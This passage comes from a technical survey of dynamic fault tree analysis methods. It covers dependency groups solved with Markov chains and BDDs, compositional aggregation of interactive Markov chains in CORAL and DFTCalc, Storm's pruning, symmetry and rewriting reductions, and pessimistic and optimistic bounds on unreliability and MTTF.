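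Dynamic and Dependent Tree Theory drops the requirement that a chain correspond to a subtree. It sorts the dependent basic events into dependency groups and models each group with a Markov chain. A Petri net, which is a simulation model, can replace the chain when a group has non-exponential distributions or complicated repair rules. Each model contains only the members of its group, however far apart they are in the tree, and supplies their joint probabilities, such as the probability that b has failed while c still works. The rest of the calculation uses a BDD. To find modules, the method gives all events in a group the same label, so that the Dutuit–Rauzy algorithm treats them as one repeated event and never separates them.

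A BDD makes this possible because its paths are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities simply add up. In an example from Andrews and Tolo, a system fails if c fails together with a or b, or if a, b, d and e all fail. The groups are {b, c} and {d, e}. With a bar for an event that has not happened, four paths lead to failure:

P(a)P(b, c) + P(a)P(b, c̄)P(d, e) + P(a)P(b̄, c) + P(ā)P(b, c).

Each term is the probability of the independent events on the path multiplied by one joint probability for each group that has events on the path. This can take more computation, because a program has to go through the BDD path by path instead of node by node, and a diagram can have far more paths than nodes. Andrews and Tolo therefore simplify the tree before building the diagram, by merging gates of the same type and combining events that always occur together. Remenyte and Andrews report that similar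 simplifications cut the size of BDDs by about half.

Ignoring dependence between components can cause large errors. In Andrews and Tolo's case study of a cooling system, two pumps share the load. Each fails at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but if one is down, the other's rate rises to 5 × 10⁻³. Repair takes 24 hours on average for one pump and 48 when both are down. Solving the Markov chain for these rates gives a long-run probability of 0.00063 that a given pump is down and 0.00021 that both are. If the pumps were independent, the second figure would be 0.0000004, about 500 times smaller. The paper gives 0.00171 for both pumps, which does not follow from its stated rates, and a few other intermediate values have similar errors. Its final probability of 0.00209 for a loss of cooling is therefore useful only for illustrating the steps.

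Tolo and Andrews (2025), in *Modelling complexity in system safety*, extend the theory from basic events to whole subtrees. In their example, one group of components stays on cold standby until another group has failed. They solve each group's subtree at many time points, interpolate a failure-time distribution from the results, and use it for a single "working to failed" step in a small Petri net. They use the net to calculate joint probabilities for the two groups, then enter the groups in the BDD as two dependent events with those probabilities. The interpolated distribution avoids the problem of using a single number for a subtree below a dynamic gate, but its accuracy depends on how closely spaced the time points are.

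Tolo and Andrews also treat separate fault trees that share components. If two trees share X1 and X2 and have no other link, their top events are independent once the states of X1 and X2 are known. An analyst can solve both trees for each of the four combinations of states, multiply the two results, weight each product by the probability of its combination, and add up the weighted products. The paper's formula leaves out the weights, and without them the "probability" that both top events happen in its example would be at least 1. The number of combinations doubles with every shared component, so the approach suits trees that share only a few. Tolo and Andrews demonstrate their extensions on small examples and give no running times, so there is still no comparison with Storm's modularization on large trees.

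## Building the chain piece by piece with interacting automata

DIFTree puts everything below a dynamic gate into one chain because a single probability per module is not enough for such a gate. A program can instead give the gate the module's whole Markov chain, shrunk as far as possible. Boudali, Crouzen and Stoelinga developed this approach in *A Compositional Semantics for Dynamic Fault Trees* (2007). Each basic event and each gate becomes a small automaton. A program joins the automata one at a time and shrinks the result after every step, so it never builds the full chain.

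Ordinary Markov chains are hard to combine. If one chain describes a switch and another describes a gate, neither includes a way for the switch's failure to change the gate's state. The automata therefore need signals as well as transition rates.

### Delays and signals

An input/output interactive Markov chain (I/O-IMC) is a CTMC with added signals. It consists of a set of states, a starting state, a set of signals and two kinds of transition. A Markovian transition has a rate λ and happens after an exponentially distributed delay, as in any CTMC. An interactive transition carries a signal, and the type of signal determines when it happens:

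- An input, written a?, waits as long as necessary until another automaton sends a.
- An output, written a!, happens at once, and every automaton with the input a? moves at the same moment.
- An internal step, written a;, also happens at once, but no other automaton can observe it.

An automaton must accept each of its inputs in every state, even if the input leaves that state unchanged, so a receiver can never block a sender. If an output and a Markovian transition leave the same state, the output always happens first, because an exponential delay has zero probability of ending immediately.

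The automaton of a cold basic event has four states:

Dormant —act?→ Active —λ→ Failing —fail!→ Failed

A cold basic event waits for an activation signal, fails at rate λ once active, and then sends a failure signal. A warm basic event has one more transition, from Dormant straight to Failing at the reduced rate dλ. A component that is in use from the start needs no activation, so its automaton needs only three states.

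A PAND gate with inputs A and B has no rates at all, only signals:

Initial —failA?→ A failed —failB?→ Failing —fail!→ Failed

Initial —failB?→ Cannot fail

An AND gate differs only in that both orders lead to Failing.

When its primary fails, a SPARE gate also sends an activation signal to the spare. Any other gate that shares the spare receives the same signal and treats the spare as taken. For an FDEP gate, Boudali and colleagues attach a small helper automaton to each dependent event instead of giving the gate its own automaton. The helper signals the event's failure as soon as the event itself or one of its triggers fails. Because of such helpers, even a SPARE gate with one primary and one spare needs seven automata, though most are tiny and some only pass a signal on.

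### Join, hide, merge, repeat

With an automaton for every element, the program runs a loop that Boudali and colleagues call compositional aggregation:

1. Pick two automata and compose them into one.
2. Hide every output that no remaining automaton listens to, which turns it into an internal step.
3. Merge equivalent states.
4. If more than one automaton is left, go back to step 1.

A state of the composed automaton is a pair, with one state from each part. The parts move together on a signal they share. Only one part moves on any other signal or on a Markovian transition. The model does not need to record how long the other part has been waiting, because all delays are exponential.

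The equivalence in step 3 is weak bisimulation, which merges states with the same visible future behaviour. Two states s and t are equivalent if they meet two conditions. First, any visible signal possible from s, perhaps with internal steps before and after it, must also be possible from t and lead to an equivalent state. Second, if internal steps can take s to a state where no immediate action is possible, they must also be able to take t to such a state, with the same total rate into every other group of equivalent states. Both conditions must also hold with s and t exchanged.

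Composition and hiding preserve this equivalence, so a program can replace any piece with its reduced version without changing the final answer. Finding the equivalent states takes time at most cubic in the number of states, which is another reason to keep every intermediate automaton small.

PAND(A, B), with rates 1 and 2, shows the loop at work. A's automaton has three states and the gate's has five. Of the 15 pairs, the composed automaton can reach only eight. After the program hides A's signal, four of these eight have no visible future: three in which B's signal came first, and one in which the gate has already announced its failure. They merge, which leaves five states. Composing the result with B, hiding B's signal and merging again leaves four:

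| State | Transitions |
|---|---|
| Start | 1 to A failed; 2 to Silent |
| A failed | 2 to Firing |
| Firing | fail! to Silent |
| Silent | none |

The state Silent now covers both a gate that has failed and a gate that will never fail, since neither will send another signal. The failed gate sent fail! before entering Silent, and the other did not. The unreliability is therefore the probability that the automaton has sent fail! by the end of the mission. For a mission ending at time 1, this is 0.2312, as before.

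### Why the cascaded PAND system collapses

The cascaded PAND system is PAND(A, PAND(C, D)), with four basic events under each letter. Nearly all of Galileo's 4,113 states for this system record which events have failed, and the loop can discard most of this information early.

Take the four events under A, each with rate 1. Until the program has joined all four to their AND gate, it has to tell them apart, and there are 16 combinations of failed and working events. After that, nothing else in the tree listens to the individual failures, so the program hides them. Two states with the same number of working events now have the same future, because with k events left the next failure comes at rate k, whichever events they are. The whole AND becomes a chain of six states:

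4 working —4→ 3 working —3→ 2 working —2→ 1 working —1→ Failing —fail!→ Failed

C and D shrink in the same way. Joining them to their PAND gate gives 22 states: 16 in which both still have working events, four in which C has failed and D has not, one in which the gate is about to signal its failure, and one silent state. Combining these with the six states of A gives 6 × 22 = 132 states, the size of the largest chain that Boudali and colleagues report, though their 2010 paper gives 133.

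The last merge removes most of these too. The top event happens only if all eight events under A and C fail before the last event under D does. The final chain only has to count the working events in those two groups, so 38 states are enough.

### CORAL against Galileo

Boudali and colleagues built the method into a program called CORAL and compared it with Galileo. The table shows the largest chain each program had to hold in memory and its running time, as reprinted by Katoen and Stoelinga. Their reprint mislabels the second row as the cascaded PAND system. That row's unreliability of 0.6579 belongs to the cardiac assist system, and the 2007 paper labels it correctly.

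| System | Galileo, states | CORAL, states | Galileo, seconds | CORAL, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascaded PAND | 4,113 | 133 | 490 | 67 |
| Cardiac assist | 8 | 36 | 1 | 94 |
| Parallel processor, groups of 4 | 32,757 | 1,325 | 13,111 | 65 |
| Parallel processor, groups of 5 | no result | 43,105 | no result | 309 |
| Parallel processor, groups of 6 | no result | 1,180,565 | no result | 1,989 |

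When both programs finished, they computed the same unreliability. CORAL was 200 times as fast on the parallel processor with groups of four. For a distributed computer with several processors, CORAL's model was only modestly smaller, with 157 states against 253.

CORAL did worse on the cardiac assist system. Galileo solves the system's three independent units separately and never needs more than eight states. CORAL joined all three units and also had to include the extra states in which an automaton is about to send a signal. But 36 states take a computer very little time to process, so most of the 94 seconds must be the overhead of running dozens of small composition and merging steps. An engineer could also split the tree into modules first and use automata only for the modules that remain.

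The rows for the parallel processor also show that the number of states still explodes. Each successive row adds one processor to each of the four groups, and the largest chain grows about thirtyfold, while the number of possible sets of failures grows only sixteenfold. CORAL starts with far fewer states than Galileo, but at this rate groups of seven would need tens of millions.

### Dense connections and the order of joining

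Boudali and colleagues expected their method to do best on trees with symmetries, or with many elements and few connections between them. They found that the older method seemed better for trees with few basic events and many interconnections. This follows from step 2 of the loop, where a program can hide a signal only after joining every automaton that receives it. In a densely connected tree, most signals have a receiver that is not joined until late in the process. Until then, the signals stay visible, and states that differ in them cannot merge.

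Katoen and Stoelinga point out that each automaton has to work in any context, so it includes behaviour that its actual tree may rule out. For example, if a subtree becomes active only after other parts have failed, its automaton still covers cases that can never arise, and the program keeps those cases until it joins the automaton with the parts that exclude them.

The order of joining does not affect the answer, but it can determine whether the computation fits in memory. If a CORAL user joined the twelve basic events of the cascaded PAND system before adding any gate, all twelve signals would still be visible, so states with different sets of failures could not be merged, and the chain would have at least 4,096 states instead of 132.

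Composing automata in a bad order can produce more states along the way than composing them all at once. Crouzen and Lang (2011), in *Smart Reduction*, give an example with three small automata that have signals but no rates. Composing all three at once gives 15 states. Starting with the first and second needs at most 12 states, while starting with the first and third needs 19. Every order ends in the same seven states after merging.

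On larger models, the largest intermediate chain can be much bigger than the final one. Boudali, Crouzen and colleagues, in *Rich Interfaces for Dependability*, applied the same loop to a nuclear reactor's cooling system with repairable parts. The final chains for its two subsystems had 10,404 and 240 states, but the largest intermediate chain had 98,056.

CORAL left the order to its user. The 2007 case studies relied on intuition about which automata interact most, and Crouzen and Hermanns (2010), in *Aggregation Ordering for Massively Compositional Models*, still described the choice of order as an open question. According to Crouzen and Lang, the only way to know which of two orders is better is to try both, so their program estimates. It favors groups of automata in which a large share of the transitions will become internal, because many states can then likely be merged. It also favors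 groups with few independent transitions, because independent transitions multiply the number of state combinations.

### DFTCalc

DFTCalc, CORAL's successor, uses this heuristic to choose the order automatically. Arnold, Belinfante and colleagues describe it in *DFTCalc* as a chain of existing programs connected by some of their own code. The user writes the tree in Galileo's text format. A translator turns every element into an automaton in LOTOS NT, a language for communicating processes, and writes a separate file that lists which automata share which signals. CADP, a toolbox for such processes, then composes the automata, hides signals and merges states that are equivalent under branching bisimulation, which is slightly stricter than weak bisimulation. Finally, the model checker MRMC or IMCA computes the unreliability, and IMCA can also compute the MTTF. The user can also compute these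 measures for a system in which some components have already failed. DFTCalc is open source, but the University of Twente's *What is DFTCalc?* notes that CADP is free only for academic use.

Using automata also removed some restrictions on the trees an engineer can draw. Galileo accepted only basic events as spares and as the dependent events of an FDEP gate, but a spare is often a complete subsystem, such as a reserve computer with its own memory and disks. Katoen and Stoelinga credit CORAL as the first tool to relax these restrictions, and DFTCalc accepts any dynamic fault tree as a spare or as a trigger. Adding a new type of gate is also easier than in a program that builds the whole chain at once, because a developer only has to supply the gate's automaton. Researchers have added cyber attacks and maintenance strategies this way.

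Arnold and colleagues found DFTCalc to be 1.2 to 2.6 times as fast as CORAL on five models. They infer that it is also faster than Galileo, but this does not hold for every tree. DFTCalc took 51 seconds on the cardiac assist system, while Galileo had taken one second on an older machine. Times from different papers are hard to compare, however. For the parallel processor with groups of four, Arnold and colleagues report 491 seconds for CORAL and the earlier table lists 65, although the unreliability is the same.

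### Races that no rule decides

Some trees do not determine what happens after a failure. Katoen and Stoelinga give an example with three basic events, here called L, X and S. The top event is a PAND of two SPARE gates that share the spare S. The left gate's primary is an OR of L and X, and the right gate's primary is X alone. If X fails first, both primaries fail at the same instant and both gates need S. If S goes to the left gate, the right gate fails first and the top event can never happen. If S goes to the right gate, the left gate fails first, and the top event happens when S fails.

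Nothing in the tree says which gate wins, and no probability describes the choice either. In the automata, two outputs are ready at the same moment and either may go first. This is nondeterminism, and a tree with such a race does not define a single CTMC. Early programs needed one, so they settled the race by a fixed rule or by a random draw, often without the engineer's knowledge. (Simultaneous failures cause several other kinds of race, which tools also settle differently.)

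I/O-IMCs keep the choice in the model until the end, so the result is a continuous-time Markov decision process, a Markov chain in which some steps are open choices. A model checker computes the lowest and highest unreliability over all ways of making these choices. In the example, suppose all three events have rate 1, S is a cold spare and the mission has length 1. If X does not fail first, the top event can still happen when L fails, then S, then X, which has probability 0.0513. If X does fail first and the right gate always wins, this adds 0.1998. The unreliability is therefore between 0.0513 and 0.2511.

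Each end of such an interval is the exact value for one way of settling the race, so more computing time will not narrow the interval. Here the ends differ by a factor of almost five, so an engineer would have to find out how the real system allocates its spare. For a pump system that Galileo could not represent, CORAL found an interval from 0.00586 to 0.00598. These ends are only about 2% apart, so for most purposes the race does not matter. The largest chain for that system had 61 states, and the run took 266 seconds.

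The method also reveals unintended races. If the final model is an ordinary CTMC, no undecided choice affects the result; if it is a decision process, the tree leaves something open. The engineer can check this only after the program has built the model. *Modularity and Determinism in Compositional Markov Models* (Crouzen, 2014) derives sufficient conditions for a composed model to be deterministic, based on which signals can trigger which others, and gives an efficient algorithm for checking them.

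## Shrinking the state space with symmetry, irrelevant failures and rewriting

A program that works on the whole tree at once, as Galileo did, can avoid generating many of the states that CORAL and DFTCalc build and later discard. In 2016, Volk and colleagues modernized Galileo's approach on top of the Storm model checker. Their program looks for failures that no longer matter, identical parts, and failure orders that make no difference, and leaves out the corresponding states as it builds the Markov chain. Other programs simplify the tree itself before building any states.

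### Failures that no longer matter

If B fails before A in PAND(A, B), A's failure has no effect, but a plain conversion to a Markov chain still gives it its own transition and state.

Volk and colleagues prune such states by giving every node one of four statuses: operational, failed, fail-safe or don't care. The program updates the gates in the usual pass up the tree, then works back down and marks a node as don't care if every parent has failed or is fail-safe. The new status overwrites the old one, so states that differ only in irrelevant history merge. This reduces PAND(A, B) from five states to four.

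The condition covers every parent because a node may feed several gates. In the three-leaf standby tree, OR(PAND(A, B), SPARE(B, C)), the PAND gate becomes fail-safe when B fails first. A feeds only that gate, so it becomes don't care, but C still matters because it has replaced B in the SPARE gate. The program drops A's transition, and the state BA disappears. AC and CA have the same statuses, so they merge, leaving six of the original eight states. With the rates used earlier, merging equivalent states at the end leaves three: the start, a state in which the failure of one particular unit brings the system down, and the failed system.

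Pruning also requires that failures be permanent. If B could be repaired, the PAND gate's inputs might still fail in the right order later, and A would matter again.

*Smart Semantics for Fault Trees*, a 2015 student paper by Spel, applies a related idea to DFTCalc. DFTCalc's automata normally wait for an activation signal, even when the component is in use from the start. Spel's algorithm finds such components and gives them smaller automata without the waiting state. Without repair, a component qualifies if it has no SPARE gate above it or belongs to the primary input of a SPARE gate that is active from the start. With repair, a primary can return to standby, so only components with no SPARE gate above them qualify.

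The change cut the largest intermediate chain from 6,438 states to 220 for a multiprocessor system and from 45,823 to 7,020 for the fault-tolerant parallel processor. The cardiac assist system went from 84 states to 49, a 42% reduction, although the paper reports 73%. The failure probabilities stayed the same in all five case studies. Running times fell by only 3 to 11%, so the number of states was evidently not what made these runs slow.

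### Identical parts

The NASA handbook already counts identical parts instead of tracking each one. Symmetry reduction extends this to whole subtrees. When two identical subtrees are in the same state and the second one suffers a fault, the program acts as though the first had suffered it. For k copies with s possible states each, the number of combinations falls from s^k to

(s + k − 1)! / (k! (s − 1)!).

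Ten copies with four states each have 1,048,576 combinations if the program distinguishes the copies and 286 if it does not.

According to Katoen and Stoelinga, two subtrees can be swapped only if they connect to the rest of the tree solely through a single static gate. The inputs of a PAND gate do not meet this condition, even if they are identical. If a state recorded only that one input had failed, the program could not determine whether the gate can still fail.

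Symmetry shrinks the state space of the cascaded PAND system, PAND(A, PAND(C, D)), far more than pruning does. The program may swap the four events under one AND gate, but it may not swap A, C and D, because they feed PAND gates. The plain chain has 4,113 states. Pruning alone reduces this only to 3,842, because most of the states record failures that still matter. Symmetry alone reduces it to 131, and the two together reduce it to 102.

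Volk and colleagues detect identical subtrees automatically, but an engineer can also declare them in the drawing. Codetta Raiteri, in *Parametric Dynamic Fault Tree and its Solution through Modularization*, draws a replicated subtree once and labels it with a parameter, such as i from 1 to 3. Parameters can be nested, so B(i, j) with i from 1 to 3 and j from 1 to 2 stands for six events. The paper's example tree represents 17 basic events with seven leaf symbols.

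The notation also helps with the calculation. Codetta Raiteri's method translates each smallest dynamic module into a Petri net whose tokens carry the parameter values. From this net, a program generates a symbolic state space, which groups states that differ only in which copies have failed. The program then replaces these modules with their failure probabilities, which leaves a static tree. It has to write out all the copies in this tree because its static solver cannot work with the compact form.

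### The order of triggered failures

Volk and colleagues treat the failures that an FDEP gate triggers as separate steps that take no time. These steps can happen in any order, so four dependent events can fail in 24 different orders.

The order of failures often has no effect. In *Fault Trees on a Diet*, Junges, Guck and colleagues give the example of a railway crossing with four sensors on one cable. The crossing fails when two sensors have failed. If the cable breaks, all four sensors fail, and it doesn't matter which fails first. Partial-order reduction checks the tree in advance for dependencies like these and explores only one order.

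The reduction would be wrong if a gate's behavior depended on the order, as when two SPARE gates lose their primaries at the same time and only one can take the shared spare. The program must then keep both orders as a nondeterministic choice, as CORAL does.

Removing harmless orders makes the chain smaller. If this leaves no open choices, Volk and colleagues can convert the model into an ordinary CTMC, which takes much less time to solve.

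### Rewriting the tree first

Fault trees are often larger than necessary, because engineers tend to follow the system's layout when they draw them, and programs that generate trees from design models add further redundant gates. Junges and colleagues therefore simplify the tree before analysis, using 28 families of rewrite rules (Katoen and Stoelinga count 29). Each rule replaces one pattern of gates with an equivalent pattern. The graph-rewriting program GROOVE applies the rules, and any fault tree tool can analyse the result.

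Some rules are simple, such as merging an OR gate with an OR gate directly below it. For PAND gates, whether merging is valid depends on the position of the inner gate. PAND(PAND(A, B), C) is equivalent to PAND(A, B, C), so the two gates can be merged. PAND(A, PAND(B, C)) is not equivalent to PAND(A, B, C), because it also fails when A fails between B and C. If all three events have equal rates, the nested gate eventually fails with probability 1/3, since it fails whenever C is last, while the flattened gate fails with probability 1/6. Junges and colleagues therefore merge PAND gates only when the inner gate is the first input. Elsewhere they use another rule, which turns PAND(A, PAND(B, C)) into an AND of PAND(B, C) and PAND(A, C).

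This second rule turns the cascaded PAND system into an AND of PAND(C, D) and PAND(A, D). That tree fails exactly when D fails after both A and C have failed, so it is equivalent to PAND(AND(A, C), D), whose first input is an AND of eight interchangeable events. Pruning and symmetry then yield 38 states directly, while CORAL's approach reaches that number only after its last merge.

Other rules depend on the surrounding tree:

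- An AND of PAND(B, C) and PAND(C, B) can never fail, so the rule replaces it by a constant. This holds only if B and C cannot fail at the same instant, for example through a common trigger. The removal must also not cut off a signal that activates a spare.
- If every input of an AND gate depends on the same trigger, the gate fails when all the inputs fail by themselves or when the trigger occurs. An OR can express this without the FDEP gate, provided that the inputs feed no other gate.

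Rewriting sometimes has to enlarge a tree before it can simplify it. For example, PAND(B, C, B) can never fail, because B would have to fail both before and after C. To show this, the program splits the gate into PAND(PAND(B, C), B), turns that into an AND of PAND(B, C) and PAND(C, B), and then applies the rule for conflicting gates. Since many rules can apply to a tree at once, Junges and colleagues use a fixed priority: they remove disconnected parts first, then eliminate superfluous gates, and restructure last. They have not shown that this order always finds the smallest tree.

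They tested the rules on 183 trees from seven case studies, running DFTCalc with and without rewriting on a desktop computer. Each run had a limit of two hours and 8,000 megabytes of memory. DFTCalc solved 125 trees without rewriting and 174 with it. For the railway crossings, the number rose from 15 to 31 out of 36. On the 125 trees that both versions solved, the total time fell from 41.3 to 18.4 hours. Rewriting typically took 7 to 12 seconds.

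On a few trees, rewriting increased the memory use or the size of the final chain. Junges and colleagues attribute this mainly to the order in which DFTCalc joins its automata. Rewriting a tree can lead to a worse order, even though the new tree is equivalent to the original.

An error in a reduction program could change the answer without anyone noticing. To prevent this, *Dynamic Fault Trees Analysis using an Integration of Theorem Proving* (Elderhalli, Hasan and colleagues, 2017) uses HOL4, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that a reduced tree is equivalent to the original, then solves the reduced tree with Storm. On five benchmark trees, including a scaled version of the cascaded PAND system, the reduced trees needed up to six times fewer states and up to 133,000 times less time than the originals. But a person has to guide the proofs, whereas GROOVE works automatically.

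### Which quantities survive

A reduction that preserves the unreliability may still give a wrong answer to another question. Volk and colleagues list what an analyst can compute after pruning and symmetry reduction:

| Quantity | Pruning | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | yes | yes |
| Probability that the system ever fails | yes | yes |
| MTTF, and variance of the time to failure | yes | yes |
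| Expected number of faults before system failure | no | yes |
| Probability that a given event has failed when the system fails | no | partly |
| Probability that a given event causes the system failure | yes | partly |

Pruning loses information about failures that have no consequences. In the three-leaf tree with the rates used earlier, an average of 2.33 parts have failed by the time the system fails. The pruned chain gives 2.17 because it omits A's failure after B's. But a failure that no longer matters cannot make the system fail, so pruning does not affect questions about the causes of system failure.

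Symmetry reduction treats the copies as interchangeable. Analyzing one particular sensor requires a chain that distinguishes it from the others, so only a weaker form of the reduction applies.

Junges and colleagues prove that every rewrite rule preserves the unreliability and the MTTF. Questions about a gate inside the tree are riskier, since the rules may have removed it. Volk and colleagues do not include partial-order reduction in their list, but it can also affect questions about causes. If the cable of the railway crossing breaks and the program always makes the sensors fail in the same order, the same sensor will always appear to cause the system failure.

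### Storm against DFTCalc

Volk and colleagues compared their program with DFTCalc on 164 trees. Both tools received trees that Junges and colleagues had already simplified, because this helps DFTCalc. Each run had a limit of one hour and eight gigabytes of memory. The table gives the unreliability results and the total time each tool needed for the trees it solved.

| Benchmark set | Trees | DFTCalc, solved | DFTCalc, seconds | Storm, solved | Storm, seconds |
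|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example computer from the NASA handbook | 42 | 38 | 28,000 | 42 | 3.1 |
| Multiprocessor system | 42 | 40 | 21,000 | 42 | 21 |
| Railway crossing | 38 | 29 | 27,000 | 38 | 2.1 |
| Sensor filter | 30 | 26 | 16,000 | 30 | 1.8 |
| Cardiac assist system | 8 | 8 | 1,300 | 8 | 0.36 |
| Alkylate plant | 4 | 4 | 360 | 4 | 0.30 |

Storm solved every tree and DFTCalc solved 145. For the railway crossings, Storm took about two seconds for all 38 trees, while DFTCalc took seven and a half hours for 29 of them.

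These figures overstate the effect of pruning and symmetry, because Storm also split the trees into modules. It could not do so for the MTTF, so the MTTF runs are a better test of the other reductions. In those runs, Storm solved 157 trees and DFTCalc solved 140. Storm took 65 seconds for the railway crossings, while DFTCalc took 27,000. Storm's lead was much smaller for the example computer, where it took 7,000 seconds for 40 trees and DFTCalc took 26,000 seconds for 36.

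Volk and colleagues also switched on the reductions one at a time for one tree from each of the four larger sets. The table shows the seconds needed to compute the MTTF.

| Tree | No reduction | Symmetry only | Pruning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example computer | 29.9 | 15.5 | 1.2 | 0.61 |
| Multiprocessor system | 334.0 | 45.6 | 1.1 | 0.21 |
| Railway crossing | 53.9 | 0.1 | 53.6 | 0.07 |
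| Sensor filter | 22.3 | 7.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |

Symmetry accounts for nearly all of the reduction in the railway crossing's state space, and pruning irrelevant failures adds almost nothing. The crossing consists of identical barriers and sensor sets, and it fails as soon as any one of them does, which leaves little time for irrelevant failures to accumulate. Pruning is more effective than symmetry in the multiprocessor system. Once a computing module has failed, its remaining parts no longer matter, but the other modules keep running, and a plain Markov chain would continue to track every failure, including those in the failed module. With modularization alone, computing the unreliability of each of the four trees took 0.2 seconds or less.

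DFTCalc still used less memory on some trees for the example computer and the multiprocessor system. Volk and colleagues explain that their symmetry reduction did not shrink the state space enough in those cases. DFTCalc merges equivalent states after every step, whether or not they come from identical subtrees. Katoen and Stoelinga add that some of Storm's speed is due to its code rather than the method.

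### From Storm to SAFEST

These reductions are now part of Storm's standard treatment of dynamic fault trees. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) describes a dedicated translation that builds only the relevant behaviour of a tree and uses its symmetries to shrink the model further. Because the result is an ordinary Markov model, the rest of Storm can analyse it without special code for fault trees.

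Storm runs from the command line. RWTH Aachen University, the University of Twente and DGB Technologies developed SAFEST, which adds a graphical interface in a web browser. Engineers can use it to draw, simplify and simulate trees, according to Storm's release notice (2023). In the simulator, an engineer can choose failures one by one and watch the status of each gate change, which can expose a mistake in the tree before any calculation.

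*SAFEST* (Volk, Irshad and colleagues, 2023) reports successful analyses of trees with up to several hundred elements. In an industrial example from BMW, *Model-Based Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems* (Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues) uses trees with up to 300 elements to compare designs for automated driving. *Dynamic fault trees*, a research page by Matthias Volk, lists other studies, of German railway stations and parts of a nuclear power plant.

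SAFEST is harder to fit into an existing workflow. According to the research project PrimaVera, it cannot import or export the common file formats of other tools, and its developers have tested it on only a limited number of case studies. Storm can also serve as a component of a larger program, as in the toolchain of *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, which automatically generates the trees for a self-adaptive robot system.

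## Bounding the failure probability from part of the state space

Even after every reduction, a chain may be too large to build. Part of the chain may be enough, however, because an engineer often needs to know only whether the unreliability is below a limit or the MTTF is above one. Most systems have few failures during a mission, so the many states with a large number of failed parts have very little combined probability. A program can leave these states out and still bound the result by assuming first the best and then the worst that could happen in them.

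In 1992, Dugan and colleagues cut off HARP's chains after two or three failures. Storm also builds a partial chain, and Hensel and colleagues note that it can extend the chain step by step until the bounds on the failure probability are close enough. The true value is certain to lie between these bounds, whereas a confidence interval from a simulation can miss it.

### A pessimistic chain and an optimistic chain

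The program starts the usual conversion but stops early, for example after a fixed number of failures. The states it has found but not expanded form the frontier. In a frontier state, the program knows which events can still happen and at what rates, but not how the tree will respond to them. Katoen and Stoelinga describe two ways to complete the chain:

- The pessimistic chain counts any further failure as a system failure. Each frontier state gets a transition to the failed state, and its rate is the sum of the rates of all events that can still happen. The real system cannot fail sooner, so this chain gives a lower bound on the MTTF.
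- In the optimistic chain, the system survives until every remaining event has happened. Each frontier state again gets one transition to the failed state, with a rate that makes the mean delay equal to the mean time until the last of these events. This gives an upper bound on the MTTF.

For two remaining events with rates a and b, the mean time until the last one is 1/a + 1/b − 1/(a + b).

For example, a tree might have three events of rate 1 and need at least two failures to bring the system down. If exploration stops after one failure, the mean time to failure can be bounded as follows. The first failure occurs after 1/3 on average. In the pessimistic chain, the system fails at the second failure, which takes another 1/2 on average, so the lower bound is 1/3 + 1/2 = 0.833. In the optimistic chain, both remaining events must happen, which takes 1 + 1 − 1/2 = 1.5 on average, so the upper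 bound is 1/3 + 1.5 = 1.833.

The true MTTF is 0.833 if the top event is a 2-out-of-3 gate and 1.833 if it is an AND gate. Each bound is therefore exact for some tree, and the program cannot tighten either one without exploring further. Expanding the three frontier states determines the true MTTF, because the 2-out-of-3 gate fails at the second failure, and the AND gate then has only one event left, for which the two assumptions coincide.

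Spares complicate the upper bound. A primary and a cold spare, each with failure rate 1, last 2 time units on average, compared with 1.5 for two units running in parallel. To keep the bound valid, a program has to account for the time a spare spends waiting.

### When the upper bound is valid

The optimistic chain is based on the assumption that the top event has happened once all basic events have happened, in any order. PAND(A, B) violates this assumption. With rates 1 and 2, the second failure comes after 1.17 time units on average, but the true MTTF is infinite because the gate never fails if B fails first. The three-leaf standby tree, OR(PAND(A, B), SPARE(B, C)), satisfies the assumption despite its PAND gate, because the SPARE gate has failed once B and C have failed.

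According to Katoen and Stoelinga, a program can check the assumption before the analysis. It translates the tree into difference logic, a restricted form of integer arithmetic whose formulas compare differences between variables. An SMT solver, which decides whether such formulas have a solution, then determines whether any order of failures would leave the system working, without going through the orders one by one.

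### Bounds on the unreliability

The optimistic chain does not give a safe lower bound on the unreliability, because its single exponential delay has the right mean but makes early failures too likely. For the AND gate over three events and a mission of length 0.1, the chain gives 0.0089, about ten times the true unreliability of 0.00086.

Ghadhab and colleagues therefore compute the upper bound on unreliability by counting every frontier state as a system failure. For the lower bound, they assume that the system never fails after entering a frontier state. This lower bound does not depend on the assumption about failure orders.

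With three events of rate 1, a mission of length 0.1 and a frontier after one failure, the unreliability is between 0 and 0.2592. The upper bound is the probability that at least one event fails. The next round gives the exact value for the 2-out-of-3 gate, 0.0254, and an interval from 0 to 0.0254 for the AND gate.

Real systems can need few rounds. In *Scalable Reliability Analysis by Lazy Verification*, Khan, Katoen and colleagues (2021) apply the method to Boolean logic-driven Markov processes, a relative of dynamic fault trees that engineers at the French power company EDF use for repairable systems. In their small example, a diesel generator backs up a grid connection. Expanding only the starting state gives an unreliability between 0 and 0.8646. Expanding the two most likely successors as well narrows the interval to between 0 and 0.0044. The true value is 0.0024.

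### Refining the bounds

If the first bounds are too far apart, the program repeats the following loop:

1. Build a fragment of the chain, using the reductions for symmetry, failure order and irrelevant failures as usual.
2. Complete it pessimistically and optimistically, and compute both bounds.
3. Stop if the bounds answer the question or are close enough.
4. Otherwise expand some frontier states and return to step 2.

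Suppose the MTTF has to be at least M. The system meets the requirement if the lower bound is at least M and violates it if the upper bound is below M. (Katoen and Stoelinga's text has "at most" in the first case, an evident slip.) An engineer who wants a number instead can set a precision. For 10%, the loop stops when

upper − lower < 0.1 · (upper + lower)/2.

In step 4, the program first expands states that the chain is likely to reach and whose bounds are far apart. Khan and colleagues consider only how likely the chain is to reach a state. In round i, they expand states until every unexpanded state has a probability below a threshold such as 2^(−i).

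Katoen and Stoelinga report that, at 10% precision, the method solved within minutes some trees for which analysing the full chain had run out of memory. The program was also always very fast at certifying a lower bound on the MTTF of at least 95% of the true value. Tightening the upper bound took 90 to 99% of the computing time.

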